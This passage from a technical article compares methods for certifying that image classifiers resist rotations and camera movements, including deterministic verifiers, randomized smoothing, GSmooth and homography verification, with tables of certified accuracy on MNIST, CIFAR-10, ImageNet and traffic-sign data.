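The PWL row shows PWL's published results because Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues couldn't run its solver. Super-DeepG was less precise than PWL when both used pieces of the same width, but more precise when it used narrower ones.

On the CIFAR-10 network, FGV certified 23% of images for rotations within ±10°, whether it used one million pieces or ten million. Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20 pieces. Someone who had only the FGV result could easily blame the network for a weakness of the verifier. FGV's plateau is odd, since narrower pieces should keep tightening the bounds. Limited numerical precision may be part of the reason, as the narrowest pieces were only 0.000002° wide.

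FGV does much better on networks trained to suit it. On one such CIFAR-10 network, it certified 63.2% of images, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in about the same time. A network's certified score therefore depends on both its robustness to rotation and how well its training matches the verifier.

For the TinyImageNet network, the gap between 18% and 59% could come from real errors or from loose bounds. Searching for angles that cause errors could narrow the gap, since each error found would lower the upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

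### Voting over rotated copies

Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks because it needs only their predictions. Fischer and colleagues add random noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. Their simplest classifier rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common predicted label.

Suppose that rotating a picture by γ and then by β gave exactly the same result as rotating it by γ + β. Rotating the picture would then only move the centre of the bell curve, and the smoothing theorem for pixel noise would also apply to rotations. The winning label would stay the same for every rotation smaller than the theorem's radius R, measured in degrees. For example, R is 31° if σ is 30°, the top label gets at least 85% of the copies (p_A) and no other label gets more than 15% (p_B).

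Some transformations do combine in this way. *TSS* uses the fact that two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, whose squared radius is the sum of theirs. It also covers changes of brightness and contrast, and whole-pixel shifts that fill the gaps with mirrored content. On ImageNet, it certified 70.0% of images for brightness changes of up to 40%, and classified 70.4% correctly under attack. It certified 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels.

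The argument fails for rotations because of interpolation. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once. If an attacker has already rotated the picture, the classifier votes on copies that have been blended twice, while copies of the original have been blended only once, and the theorem doesn't cover this difference.

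### Allowing for interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues deal with this difference by bounding its size:

‖ rotate(rotate(x, γ), β) − rotate(x, γ + β) ‖₂ ≤ E

They then replace the base classifier with one already smoothed with pixel noise, which gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of E from its input. The vote for each angle is now itself the result of a vote over noisy copies of the rotated image. For MNIST, they use 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies per angle, which requires two million runs of the network per image.

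On ImageNet, finding the largest error over all the attacker's angles took too long, so they used the largest error over ten random angles. They state that the resulting certificates hold only against random attacks. Their summary reports certificates for 50% of images within ±30° on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version, but these have the same restriction and don't guarantee robustness to the worst angle.

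*TSS* puts the noise on the pixels instead. A single norm ball around the upright picture can't cover a large rotation, but many small balls around slightly different rotations can. The method rotates the picture to N angles αᵢ and certifies an ℓ2 ball around each result. Let R be the smallest certified radius, and let x_α be the picture rotated by α. If the smoothed classifier gives the correct label at every αᵢ and

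the maximum over α of [ the minimum over i of ‖ x_α − x_αᵢ ‖₂ ] < R

then every rotated picture lies inside one of the balls, and the label is correct at every angle. To bound the distance on the left, *TSS* compares pictures at a finer set of angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the remaining gaps. On CIFAR-10, it used 556 main angles and 200 finer ones between each neighbouring pair. Only the main angles require running the network, which saves most of the computation.

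Both approaches need an explicit formula for the transformation, which is hard to obtain for zoom blur or pixelation. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, trained a second network to imitate the transformation, in the form H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)), where θ is its strength. They add noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the strength and noise with standard deviation σ₂ inside the imitating network. The certified strength is

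R = (1/(2M)) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ), with M = the maximum of √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² )

where D measures how far the transformation is from combining neatly with itself. If D is zero, M is 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the usual one. The imitation isn't perfect, so they reduce R to R(1 − Aε), where ε limits the imitation error and A is a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier.

The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the limit ε. An average error measured on examples wouldn't be enough, because the proof has to cover the worst strength for each picture. Estornell and colleagues raise a similar concern, that the accuracy of learned imitations in general is hard to know.

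The table compares certified accuracies for rotation.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° | ImageNet, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | 98% (±30°) | 65% | not reported | not reported |
| Fischer and colleagues | 82% (±50°) | 37% | 22% | 16%, random attacks only |
| *TSS* | 97.4% (±50°) | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| *GSmooth* | 95.7% (±50°) | 65.6% | not reported | not reported |

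The rows come from different networks and test images, so small differences between them mean little. Super-DeepG's certificate is a deterministic proof about a single small network, while the other certificates apply to the result of a vote and have a small chance of being wrong.

*GSmooth* is less accurate than *TSS* on rotation but covers more transformations. On CIFAR-10, it certified 44.6% of images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. Hao and colleagues measured 25.5% accuracy under attack for defocus blur, so the certified accuracy is close to the true worst case.

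### What the proof costs in accuracy

The *TSS* certificates give a lower bound on the smoothed classifiers' worst-case accuracy, and attacks on the same classifiers give an upper bound. For rotations within ±10° on CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy lies between 70.6% (certified) and 76.4% (under attack). For rotations within ±30° on ImageNet, it lies between 30.4% and 37.8%. Both ranges come from samples of 500 test images.

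The certified ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the same rotation attacks, the ordinary network scored 37.0%, almost as high as the certified one. When the attacks changed the picture's size by up to 30%, the ordinary network scored 49.8% and the certified one 36.4%. The ordinary network's true worst-case accuracy could be lower, since nobody has a proof for it. But a developer who chose the certified classifier would get a guarantee along with many more errors on ordinary pictures, and perhaps no better accuracy against the attacks tested.

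Interpolation accounts for much of this loss of accuracy. For brightness changes, where *TSS* can use the simple argument, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 72.2%. For rotation, the base network must tolerate strong pixel noise just to cover the small differences between images rotated by neighbouring angles.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a flat picture imitates a camera that rolls about its line of sight. Turning the camera sideways or tilting it up or down changes the perspective, so a square road sign no longer looks square. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the deterministic method to such movements.

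A homography is the formula that links two views of the same flat surface. It moves a point at (u₀, v₀) to a new horizontal position

u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)

and the vertical position has the same denominator. The nine numbers h depend on the camera's movement and its position relative to the surface. Ordinary rotations and shifts have a denominator of 1. In a homography, it varies with depth, which makes distant parts of the surface look smaller.

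If the denominator reached zero, the pixel value could jump and the Lipschitz argument would fail. Durand and colleagues calculated that, for sideways turns, the denominator reaches zero only at 72° or more, far beyond the angles they tested, so they could adapt PWL to bound each pixel as before.

They certified networks from an annual verification competition on 100 images per dataset. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

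| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Tilt up or down of 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Sideways turn of 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The verifier may be responsible for part of these results, which Durand and colleagues interpret as weaknesses of the networks. On the traffic signs, 178 runs hit the time limit without an answer. When a run does find a failure, it may be a picture that satisfies the pixel bounds but that no camera could take.

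The MNIST scores also fall steeply as the range of sideways turns widens, from 76% for 0–1° to 25% for 0–5° and zero for 0–10°. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range into smaller pieces. Using narrower pieces raised Super-DeepG's score on MNIST by 12 points, so it might well raise these scores too.

Aviation motivates much of this work, because regulators want evidence that a vision system will behave safely in foreseeable conditions. Durand and Gariel work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft company, and Super-DeepG comes from Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Durand and colleagues tested a network that detects whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm, a distance an airliner on approach covers in less than two milliseconds, and 1%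 for rotations of 1°.

This network was not trained for robustness, so better training might improve the result. Super-DeepG's developers want to verify systems that locate a runway during landing, but their method so far covers only classification. A proof that the label stays "runway" wouldn't show that the system locates the runway correctly.

### Outside the certified set

A certificate for rotation does not cover rotation combined with other changes. As the grid searches showed, a network can resist rotations and shifts separately and still fail when they occur together. Developers can certify combinations, but with lower certified accuracy. On ImageNet, adding brightness changes of up to 20% and a tiny pixel perturbation to the ±30° rotations lowered *TSS*'s certified accuracy from 30.4% to 26.6%.

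For deterministic methods, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 100 intervals per parameter, Super-DeepG's correction step needs 10,000 cells for two parameters and 100 million for four. The usual methods transform the whole image at once, whereas objects in a real scene move separately. Estornell and colleagues bound each object separately, then combine the bounds into one image, but their tests use simple simulated machines, such as a pole balancing on a cart.

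The proof also depends on a mathematical model of how the picture changes. *TSS*'s brightness certificate assumes that pixel values can rise above full white, but image files clip them at the limit. The homography method assumes known lens distortion, an unobstructed view and, unless the camera only turns on the spot, a flat surface. The way the empty edges are filled also affects certified accuracy. For sideways turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, filling them with a reflection of the picture instead of black raised certified accuracy from 34% to 42%.

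If the real camera behaves differently from the model the theorem assumes, the theorem is still true but may not cover the pictures the classifier receives. For example, a certificate for rotated image files doesn't strictly cover photographs from a tilted camera, because those aren't made by interpolating between the pixels of an upright photograph.

Finally, a certified accuracy describes a set of test images, so it doesn't show which new images are safe. Super-DeepG's 65% on CIFAR-10 comes from 100 images, which gives it a standard error of 4.8 points as an estimate for new images.

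Running the verifier on each new image isn't enough for rotations, because the image may already be rotated when it arrives, and rotating an interpolated image back doesn't restore the original. Norm balls don't have this problem because distance is the same in both directions. Fischer and colleagues therefore calculate a set that contains every original that could have produced the received image, and use it to bound the interpolation error.

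They tested this on MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of them correctly, and for 81% it could certify that the unseen original would get the same label. They report this kind of guarantee only for MNIST and note that calculating the possible originals can lose a lot of precision.
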